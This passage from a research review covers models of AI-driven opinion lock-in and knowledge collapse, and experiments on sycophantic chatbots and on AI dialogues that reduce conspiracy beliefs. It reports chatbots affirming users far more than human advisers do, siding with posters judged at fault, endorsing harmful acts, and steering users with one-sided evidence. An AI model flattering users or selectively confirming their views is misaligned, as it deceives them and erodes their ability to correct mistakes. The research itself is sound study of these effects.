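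The prediction of lock-in depends mostly on the assumption that users treat the AI as independent. If they could subtract their own past contributions from its answer, there would be no loop. Partial awareness of those contributions would act like a smaller λ₂. The prediction also depends heavily on how λ₁ changes with the number of users. If λ₁ stayed fixed, a service with hundreds of millions of users would be far above the threshold at almost any level of trust. If the AI instead gave all its users together only the weight of one person, the factor would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and remark that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

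In the main version, trust also never changes. The appendix extends the result to trust that varies over time and between people, but what matters for error-correction is whether trust falls when the AI is wrong. People in a locked-in group keep taking measurements that disagree with the broadcast. If enough of them noticed and trusted the AI less, the factor could drop below one and the group could recover. Conlon and Schwardmann's argument that people learn to discount flattery gives some reason to expect this, although a shared error is harder to notice than a compliment.

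Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in ordinary language. Copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, plus an "authority" that read everyone's opinions and summarized them. On all four topics the opinions converged, usually near one extreme. On whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should be remembered as a failure for not retiring, two opposed camps had merged into a single cluster after 200 rounds. But the convergence is unsurprising, because the simulated people were copies of one model, told to consult the authority and given no new evidence. The team also looked for a narrowing of ideas in real chat logs.

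Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, added the checking that this model lacks. People in their model pass errors to each other, pick up others from an AI, and discard a share δ of them in each period by verifying or forgetting. The AI retrains on what people believe. If μ is the share of information that comes from the AI, and human contact multiplies errors by α, their equations imply that without any filtering of AI content errors die out when

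(1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ] < 1.

If α is 1.2 and μ is 0.3, people need to discard a little over 12% of errors per period. If human contact doesn't multiply errors (α = 1), any amount of checking is enough. Whether the loop is dangerous therefore depends heavily on how much people still check.

### Good advice that erodes shared knowledge

In the models above, the AI passes on bad evidence or stale opinions. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead assumes that the AI gives accurate advice without flattering anyone, and that people use it sensibly. Society can still end up worse off, because good advice removes one of people's reasons to learn.

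The model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone (such as how diseases work), from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case (such as a particular patient's symptoms). A good decision needs both. When a doctor works hard on a difficult case, she learns about the patient and also learns a little about medicine that her colleagues can use. But she makes the effort for her patient, and nobody pays her for what it adds to general knowledge.

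General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its precision at the start of a period, the community's uncertainty at the start of the next is

1 / (X + λIe) + Σ²,

where e is each person's effort, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² is the uncertainty that changes in the world add. Without enough effort, uncertainty rises every period.

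When an AI gives people accurate advice on their own cases, they gain less from working those cases out themselves, so they make less effort. Their decisions may still improve, but less general knowledge reaches the next cohort. This makes effort even less rewarding, because facts about a patient, for example, are of little use to someone who doesn't understand disease. In the extreme case, people stop making the effort that renews shared general knowledge and it disappears, an outcome called knowledge collapse.

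In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, whether scarce general knowledge recovers or keeps shrinking depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. They measure this by an elasticity, ε. If ε is 4, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. Knowledge recovers if ε is below 4 and keeps shrinking if it is above 4. This is because halving already scarce knowledge reduces the effort needed to maintain what remains to about a quarter, while the effort people actually make falls by a factor of 2^(ε/2). If ε is 2, people still make half their earlier effort, which is more than enough to maintain the remaining knowledge, so it recovers. If ε is 6, effort falls to an eighth and knowledge shrinks further.

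Below that line, a more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge but can't destroy it. Above it, a society can settle at either a high level of knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with, and the more accurate the AI, the more knowledge the society must start with to avoid collapse. Past a critical accuracy, the high level can no longer be sustained, and knowledge falls towards zero even in a society that was managing well. Under mild conditions, long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

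Better pooling of human knowledge has the opposite effect, because when more people share what they learn, the same effort produces more general knowledge and further effort becomes more worthwhile. This raises welfare wherever the high-knowledge outcome exists and lets society tolerate a more accurate AI. But the protection grows slowly. Once the pool is large, each tenfold increase in its size raises the critical accuracy by only about the same amount. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider withholding the AI's advice entirely while knowledge recovers, then capping its accuracy.

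Franker chatbots wouldn't prevent this, because the cause is AI replacing human effort, not validation. Sycophancy could make it worse, because someone who mistakes flattery for accurate advice will also cut back on effort, but without getting better decisions.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the by-product is a real problem but raise several objections to the model. The most important is that nobody has measured ε, on which the whole result depends. It probably also differs between occupations, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and won't stop learning just because a machine answers well. The figure of 4 also depends on the model's assumptions. In an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, it doubles to 8 if general knowledge falls only with the square root of effort.

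Kallel and El Louadi also dispute the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. When they let AI supply general knowledge in their model, that knowledge could no longer collapse completely, but more accurate personal advice still reduced it. The outcome then depends on whether AI adds more general knowledge than it displaces, which may well differ between structural biology and, say, running a school.

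Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it lives for one period and works only for a private return. Real societies include older experts who teach and maintain standards, and Robbins compares them to the grandmothers whose help, according to some anthropologists, shaped human evolution. An AI that advises novices doesn't remove an expert's reasons for teaching. Even a few such experts would keep supplying some general knowledge, so zero general knowledge would no longer be a steady state.

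Robbins is right that the level would not fall to zero, but a society with few experts could still get stuck at a low one. Overlapping generations also create a problem, because today's experts learned by doing work that novices may now hand to an AI. If fewer novices learn, there will be fewer experts in thirty years. Adding generations to the model might therefore postpone the decline more than prevent it, unless institutions paid people to develop expertise for its own sake.

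The model also assumes that accurate personal advice is worthless to anyone who lacks general knowledge. This is reasonable for a doctor who has to interpret a recommendation, but less so for an investor whose AI chooses and buys the shares. If people can benefit from advice they don't understand, losing general knowledge harms them less in the short run, although they also lose the ability to notice when the advice is wrong.

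### One AI that averages a divided society

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI trains on a population's beliefs and the population listens to the AI. It starts from the statistician Morris DeGroot's standard model, in which each person receives one noisy piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages their opinion with those of the people they listen to. Everyone eventually agrees, and the consensus would be best if it weighted each person's evidence equally, but evidence from people with larger audiences usually gets more weight.

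Suppose a society has a majority group twice the size of its minority, and any two people are five times as likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. The majority makes up 67% of the population, so its evidence should get 67% of the weight. Without any AI, its evidence gets 76%, because people mostly hear from members of the larger group.

The AI averages everyone's beliefs, with weights that reflect how well its training data represent each group. Its next output is ρ times its last output plus (1 − ρ) times this average, so a low ρ means it updates fast. People then mix the AI's output with what they hear from each other. The table applies the published formula to an AI whose training data represent both groups in proportion to their size.

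| Weight people give the AI | Majority's influence without AI | With a fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | With a slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 76% | 72% | 69% |
| 5% in the majority, 60% in the minority | 76% | 79% | 72% |

If both groups rely on the AI equally, it brings the majority's influence closer to the ideal 67%, and a slow AI does this better than a fast one. If mainly the minority relies on it, a fast AI is worse than no AI. Members of the minority replace much of their own opinion with a summary dominated by the majority, and the AI soon learns this changed opinion as if it were the minority's own. A slow AI keeps a longer record of what people thought before they influenced each other.

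Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether any choice of training weights would improve on having no AI across a whole range of societies, with different degrees of segregation and every possible pattern of reliance. Their theorem shows that such a choice exists if the AI updates more slowly than some threshold, but practically none exists if it updates faster. The standard is demanding, since a fast AI can fail it while still helping in most of the societies considered, but it is sensible for a developer who doesn't know who talks to whom.

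Slow updating does no harm in this model because the truth never changes and nobody receives new evidence after the start. During an epidemic or a war, an AI that preserved old opinions would preserve errors. Slow updating therefore helps mainly on questions where the evidence is already available and the main danger is losing some of it.

Acemoglu and colleagues then compared one global AI with specialized local ones. In this version, each group has first-hand information about a different topic. Hospital staff, for example, might know about local health, and factory workers about local jobs. Each local AI trains only on the group that is informed about its topic, and that group also relies on it most. The local systems improved learning on both topics compared with no AI. Replacing them with one global system always made learning worse on at least one topic, because a single set of training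 weights can't favour the informed group on both topics.

The advantage of specialization is partly built into these assumptions, since they treat it as already known which group is informed about what. In practice, a local AI could just as easily serve a community with confident but mistaken views about its own topic. The result also might not apply to a global chatbot trained to give more weight to doctors on medicine and to lawyers on law, because "global" here means using the same weights for every topic. Still, separate systems help with error correction, since a mistake in one doesn't automatically spread to the others, which leaves somebody able to notice it.

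### Drifting apart or growing alike

These models disagree about where society is heading, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the AI tells people.

| Model | What the AI tells people | Where their views go |
|---|---|---|
| Flattered user | Whatever supports the opinion each has just stated | Fragmentation, as users become certain of different things |
| Lock-in | The crowd's combined opinion | Homogenization around an answer that new evidence can't shift |
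| Knowledge collapse | Accurate advice about each person's own case | Neither, though everyone loses shared general knowledge |
| AI aggregator | A weighted average of everyone's beliefs | Homogenization around a consensus that may overweight one group |

Real chatbots probably do more than one of these things at once, and one effect could hide another. If chatbots made some users more certain of one view and others more certain of its opposite, the average opinion might not change, and an AI trained on that average would show no sign of the shift. Researchers would have to measure the spread of people's beliefs and how confident people are in them, as well as the average.

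To apply the model of the flattered user, researchers would need to know π, how often a chatbot supports a view regardless of the evidence. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimated it at 50–70% from an audit of several AI models. But Batista and Griffiths report that, in the same audit, the AI changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Some of the other cases were presumably agreement with users who were right. *BASIL* (2025) offers a method for separating justified agreement from unjustified agreement, by comparing how far an AI shifts towards a user's view with how far it should shift given the information the user supplied. Researchers would also need to know how much weight users give to a chatbot's evidence, and whom else they ask before acting.

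The lock-in model depends on two quantities that are harder to measure. The first is how much a shift in users' opinions changes the next version of the AI, which only developers can easily measure. The second is how far users mistake the AI's answer for independent evidence. An experiment could test this by showing people the same answer and telling half of them that it summarises the views of people like themselves. If being told this made no difference to how much the answer swayed them, they would probably be counting their own side's opinions twice.

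To study knowledge collapse, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and counting what their members contribute publicly, such as documentation and worked explanations. Researchers should distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, and check whether the work has merely moved somewhere private, which could also explain the decline of public forums. Kallel and El Louadi also expect the AI's advice to get worse as shared knowledge thins, but that prediction comes from their simplified version of the model. In the original equations, the advice stays as accurate as before, but people lose the knowledge they need to use it.

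Testing the aggregator model would require data on how quickly new opinions enter an AI's training, whose opinions these are, and which groups rely on the AI most. Data on which groups rely on it may be the most useful to collect first, since the same fast AI helped or harmed in the example above depending on who relied on it most.

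## Experiments on what agreeable AI does to beliefs and decisions

The mathematical models don't establish how much weight people give to a chatbot's agreement. Since 2025, several teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that agree with them, challenge them or behave as usual. In some experiments, agreement made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. In another, an agreeable chatbot moved people with opposite leanings closer together. The teams compared agreeable AI with different alternatives, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

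### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. An AI classifier marked whether each answer explicitly approved or disapproved of what the person asking had done or planned to do.

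The paper's best-known finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, where 49% is a difference in percentage points. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), humans approved in 39% of the answers that took a clear stand. The models approved in 77% to 94% of theirs, with an average of 87%. That is a gap of about 48 points, and it means the models approved more than twice as often as humans. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mistakenly took the 49% to mean that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user.

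These percentages exclude answers that took no clear stand, which made up 68% of the human answers and 57–86% of the models', depending on the model. The counts imply that, across all answers, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and humans 12%. The difference in disapproval is larger, with humans openly objecting in 19% of their answers and the models in only about 3%. The lack of objections probably matters more for error correction than the extra approval.

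Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged that the poster behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers in which they took a position. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that developers have since replaced.

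### Agreement compared with criticism

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such answers affect people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted. They read either a reply that took their side or one that told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the differences in ratings between people who received agreement and people who received criticism.

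| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The published confidence intervals imply that the live-chat difference was roughly 0.6 standard deviations for how right people felt and 0.25 for how willing they were to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Neither a friendlier tone nor a label saying that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to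 make amends.

One possible reason is that the agreeable chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical chatbot did.

In the live chats, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The agreeable one had the opposite instructions. The experiments therefore compared praise with blame, and the blame may have caused much of the difference in results. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

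It is also unclear how many people in the live chats were in the wrong. The team deliberately chose ambiguous quarrels, so some participants who saw no need to apologise may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that agreement makes people less likely to correct their mistakes, because outsiders had already judged the participant's side to be at fault.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with the chatbot, which was instructed to validate the views of one group, instructed to question those of another,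 and given no special instructions for the third. A control group talked with it about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the chat, participants rated their position on gun control and how certain they were of it. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Talking with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. Validation also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

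Conlon and Schwardmann describe the attitude results more cautiously, saying that the standard models had no effect and the specially prompted ones shifted attitudes only sometimes. So the experiments provide no evidence that discussing even very divisive topics with an ordinary chatbot made people more extreme than chatting about pets did.

### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory of selective evidence with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence. Participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right, saw another sequence, and repeated this until they had made three guesses. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people think of something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two".

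The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot. The confidence column shows the average change between the first and third guesses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chose sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chose sequences that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
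| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Had no instructions about choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% | not given here |

Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the chatbot replies with 8, 10, 12. If the numbers run from 1 to 20, only eight sequences fit the guess, while 1,000 fit the true rule. Someone who thinks the chatbot picked at random from all the valid sequences should conclude that 8, 10, 12 is 125 times as likely under their own rule as under the true one. But the chatbot picked it because of the guess and would have done so under either rule, so the sequence is no evidence for either, and the person becomes more confident without getting closer to the answer.

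A random sequence such as 14, 4, 10 rules out several narrow guesses at once. Most people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they knew they hadn't found it. Sequences that only contradicted a person's guess helped less. For example, 2, 8, 14 rules out "going up by two" but not "increasing even numbers", which may be why the contradicting chatbot did not lead to significantly more discoveries than the confirming one.

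More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), but the gap is too small to explain a fivefold difference in discovery. A bigger limitation is that everyone used a chatbot. In Wason's original experiment, people chose their own test sequences and mostly picked ones that fitted their guess. An ordinary chatbot may therefore only repeat a mistake that people already make alone.

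### Agreeable AI compared with no AI

Conlon and Schwardmann included the no-chat control that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 US adults, each of whom completed ten of 30 tasks. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. All 30 came from an earlier study by other economists, and Conlon and Schwardmann left out only one of that study's tasks, so they had little room to choose ones that would suit a particular result.

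For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. In about a third of the tasks, they then decided without any chat. In the rest, they talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots before deciding, both running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The ordinary chatbot had a prompt that imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT. The extra-sycophantic one had the same prompt plus an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

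Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. About 62% of the arguments it raised were supportive, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

To see what this did to decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned in opposite directions, such as those inclined to send a stranger a lot of money and those inclined to send little. Without AI, the final choices of two such groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, each group moved about 0.1 standard deviations towards the other, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. Convergence was significant at the 10% level in ten tasks, and divergence in one, which asked what people would pay for coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann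 found no divergence for moral, financial or subjective tasks as a group.

With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, the share of supportive arguments rose to 77%, and most of the convergence disappeared. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations narrower than without AI, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error ranges from about 0.10 narrower to 0.04 wider, so any average divergence was small.

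The figure of 0.22 may overstate the convergence. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anything that made decisions more random would also make opposed groups look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with participants' certainty about which option was better, the average convergence fell to 0.13. The chat also gave people three more minutes between stating a leaning and acting on it. Longer chats did not produce more convergence, but nearly all of them lasted between two and a half and four minutes, so this is weak evidence about the difference between a three-minute delay and none. A control group that chatted about something else, as in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, would have separated the effect of the advice from that of the delay.

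People's answers can also converge without becoming more accurate. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by a modest 0.12 standard deviations. On tasks without one, people also became more confident, and nobody can check whether that confidence was justified. If two people give more similar amounts to a stranger after consulting the same AI, they may have understood the choice better, or they may both have moved towards whatever amount the AI suggests, which would be a form of homogenization. It would also matter whether people's remaining mistakes on a question such as the tax bill became more alike.

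Of the 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 85% said the chatbot would probably be sycophantic, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have encouraged pessimism by raising the subject of sycophancy before asking for predictions. Of the few who predicted convergence, nearly three-quarters expected flattery to backfire, so that more of it would bring people closer together, but in the experiment more flattery had the opposite effect.

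### One-sided facts do more than praise

Three of the teams found signs that selective evidence changes minds more than compliments do. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, with 1,183 people and three AI models, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. People using Batista and Griffiths' praising chatbot, which was not told which sequences to show, did not make fewer discoveries than people using the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supportive arguments best predicted people's choices, followed by the chatbot's agreement and then flattery.

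A developer who trained a chatbot to stop complimenting people might therefore make it less pleasant but not much less misleading. Users would also lose a warning sign, because a compliment is easier to notice than a missing counterargument.

### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison group explains much of the apparent conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann found that neither chatbot drove people apart compared with deciding alone, but that people who used the extra-sycophantic chatbot ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who used the ordinary one. Without a control group, they would have had only the second result and could have correctly reported that sycophancy drives people apart, much as Cheng and Rathje found.

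| Study | Agreeable AI compared with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that blames the user | Judgment of one's own conduct, and willingness to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | AI that questions the user, ordinary AI, or a chat about pets | Political attitudes, certainty and self-image |
| Batista and Griffiths | AI that shows random or contradicting examples | Discovery of a rule, and confidence |
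| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Decisions, many of them for money |

The right comparison depends on what a chatbot replaces. Someone who would otherwise have decided alone resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's control group, and will probably gain a little from the chat. Someone who would otherwise have asked a frank friend or relative may lose an objection. The human advisers in Cheng and colleagues' data openly disapproved about six times as often as the models did, so replacing them with chatbots would remove many objections. But few people are as harsh as a chatbot instructed to condemn everything, so the experiments probably exaggerate the loss.

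The kind of judgment also matters, which may be why ordinary chatbots affected decisions in one study but not political attitudes in another. Most adults already know the main arguments about abortion or gun control, so an ordinary chatbot can add little. Far fewer know how to work out the best split of a budget or the likely return on a fund, so even slanted advice on these questions can contain something useful.

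Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks also differ greatly from a quarrel. Participants decided how to treat a stranger in the next few minutes, and the chatbot had the same description of the situation as they did. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people judged something they had already done to someone they knew, and the chatbot had only their account. Admitting a mistake in that situation hurts self-respect, and the user may leave out facts that support the other person. Conlon and Schwardmann mention politics and conflict between people as areas where validation may have stronger effects.

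The experiments also gave different results on how closely ordinary chatbots resemble specially prompted ones. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue their participants' conversations, they endorsed the user's actions about as often as the agreeable chatbot did. In the number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm people's guesses. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the ordinary chatbot was clearly more balanced than the extra-sycophantic version. A chatbot may therefore be fairly even-handed about investments but one-sided about a user's marriage, and a single sycophancy score would not show the difference.

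Together, these experiments give good evidence that agreeable AI corrects people less than a critic would, but little evidence that an ordinary chatbot leaves people more mistaken than they would have been alone.

### Whether people see through flattery

People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment seemed to correct for the chatbot's bias. Most of the arguments they heard favoured their own side, and the researchers found no sign that opposing arguments carried extra weight. If people had simply added up the arguments, they should have moved further in the direction they were leaning, but they moved back towards the other side. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation that people learn to discount flattery. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, as you would expect if they had learned how much support is normal. But they also found the chats more useful, so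 they may just have paid more attention.

Other results count against this explanation. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the validating chatbots were unbiased. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one (in 7% and 8% of their written reflections). Participants also trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI-written, but it influenced them just as much.

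People can discount a bias without being aware of it. A regular user of restaurant reviews may treat four stars as mediocre without deciding that reviewers are too generous. Such a habit would correct only for the usual amount of bias, which fits the weaker convergence with the extra-sycophantic chatbot.

In Chandra and colleagues' model, users who know that a chatbot may flatter them are still more likely to spiral into a false belief than users of an impartial one. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University (UNU), calls the spiral structurally guaranteed, however sceptical the user is at first. The model does not show this, because most of the informed users in it avoid the spiral.

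The experiment and the model can both be right, because the experiment measured average effects while the model concerns a rare disaster. If one participant in 200 had been drawn three standard deviations further towards their original leaning, the average gap between the groups would have widened by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little for Conlon and Schwardmann to detect. The chats in the experiment also lasted about nine messages, whereas the simulated conversations ran for 100 rounds. The experimental results are therefore reassuring about typical short consultations, but they provide very little evidence about the few people who talk to a chatbot for weeks about one idea.

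### Whether the market rewards more flattery

Cheng and colleagues worry that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy. Their participants rated agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones. In two of the experiments, participants' ratings of how likely they were to use the AI again were also 13% higher after agreeable replies. Rathje and colleagues' participants also chose validating chatbots over disagreeable ones. But people who prefer agreement to criticism may not want ever more agreement.

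Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by asking people, after each chat, whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task. They acted on the answers of a randomly chosen 1% of participants, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. About 65% of the answers favoured the same chatbot, but the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the extra-sycophantic version. People also rated that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. These differences are tiny, and the difference in demand is only marginally significant, but they don't support the idea that users want more flattery than they already get.

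Some people may simply dislike being opposed. In a small experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave an average trust rating of 5.5 to a balanced chatbot, 5.2 to one that reinforced their views and 4.6 to one that opposed them. Developers may therefore lose little or no trust by making a chatbot balanced rather than agreeable.

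However, ordinary chatbots do not seem balanced when people ask about relationships. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

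Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the extra-sycophantic one. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The test covered only first replies to questions about economic decisions, so it could miss a change in how chatbots handle long personal conversations.

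Competition therefore does not seem to be making chatbots more sycophantic, at least on this measure, but it has not made them neutral either. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. Their experiment did not offer participants a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it can't show whether people would choose one.

### What a single session leaves out

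An apology is a small-scale form of error correction in which one person objects, and the other considers the objection and then admits the mistake. Cheng and colleagues showed that an AI's reply can influence that admission, at least in what people write and intend a few minutes later. But the person they had quarrelled with was not there to respond. In ordinary life that person may object again, or a friend may take their side, and a user whom a chatbot has reassured may still apologise days later.

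Repeated use could also change whom people turn to. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed a representative US sample for three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. The research offers early evidence on whether users come to avoid disagreement, which a single session can't measure. However, three weeks is short compared with the years over which people form friendships or learn to take criticism at work.

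The results are also hard to apply to institutions, because the experiments assigned individuals to chatbots and then measured those individuals. How well a journal catches errors depends on whether someone volunteers to referee a paper, whether the referee and the editor overlook the same flaw, and whether the author responds to the report. An experiment can't detect changes in any of these if every participant works alone and leaves after an hour. It also can't show how an institution would adapt, for example by asking for a second human referee once editors noticed that reports had become too lenient.

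Researchers could get closer to an answer by randomising whole groups. They might give some editorial teams an ordinary chatbot, some a less sycophantic one and some none, then plant errors in the manuscripts and count how many each team catches over several months. They would also need to record who raised each objection and whether anyone acted on it.

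## Experiments in which AI challenges, mediates or corrects

AI can also challenge people or help them settle a disagreement. Two 2024 papers in *Science* are still the best-known evidence that AI could help society correct its errors. In one, an AI argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI drafted statements on divisive political questions for small groups to endorse.

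### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that the theory was true. They then spent about eight minutes talking with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their reasons and told to change their minds. A control group talked with the same AI about an unrelated topic.

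In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the AI than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Belief dropped by about a fifth from its starting level. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs meet emotional needs and so resist evidence. In the first experiment, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended up below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters still rated their theory at 50 or more. The reduction showed no sign of fading after ten days or two months.

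*Science* later published a warning about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues' corrected data archive, posted in September 2026, covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still shows a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who had reproduced the result with students in two independent experiments. Correcting the record took two years, even though the data had been public from the start.

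### Which part of the conversation works

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 1,290 people and changed one feature at a time.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Made the AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
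| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so the back-and-forth was not essential either. People who trusted AI less changed their minds less, but their views still shifted by about 11 points.

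The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the whole effect, so a warning about the AI's purpose might matter somewhat. But the pattern fits the finding from experiments on sycophancy that one-sided facts change minds more than praise does. It also suggests that a human critic with the same evidence could do as well. The AI contributes the knowledge needed to answer almost any believer's particular reasons.

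The method also works on politically charged beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The conversations reduced their confidence in the claims more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong did, and arguments tailored to people's values worked no better than tailored information. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction in antisemitic beliefs.

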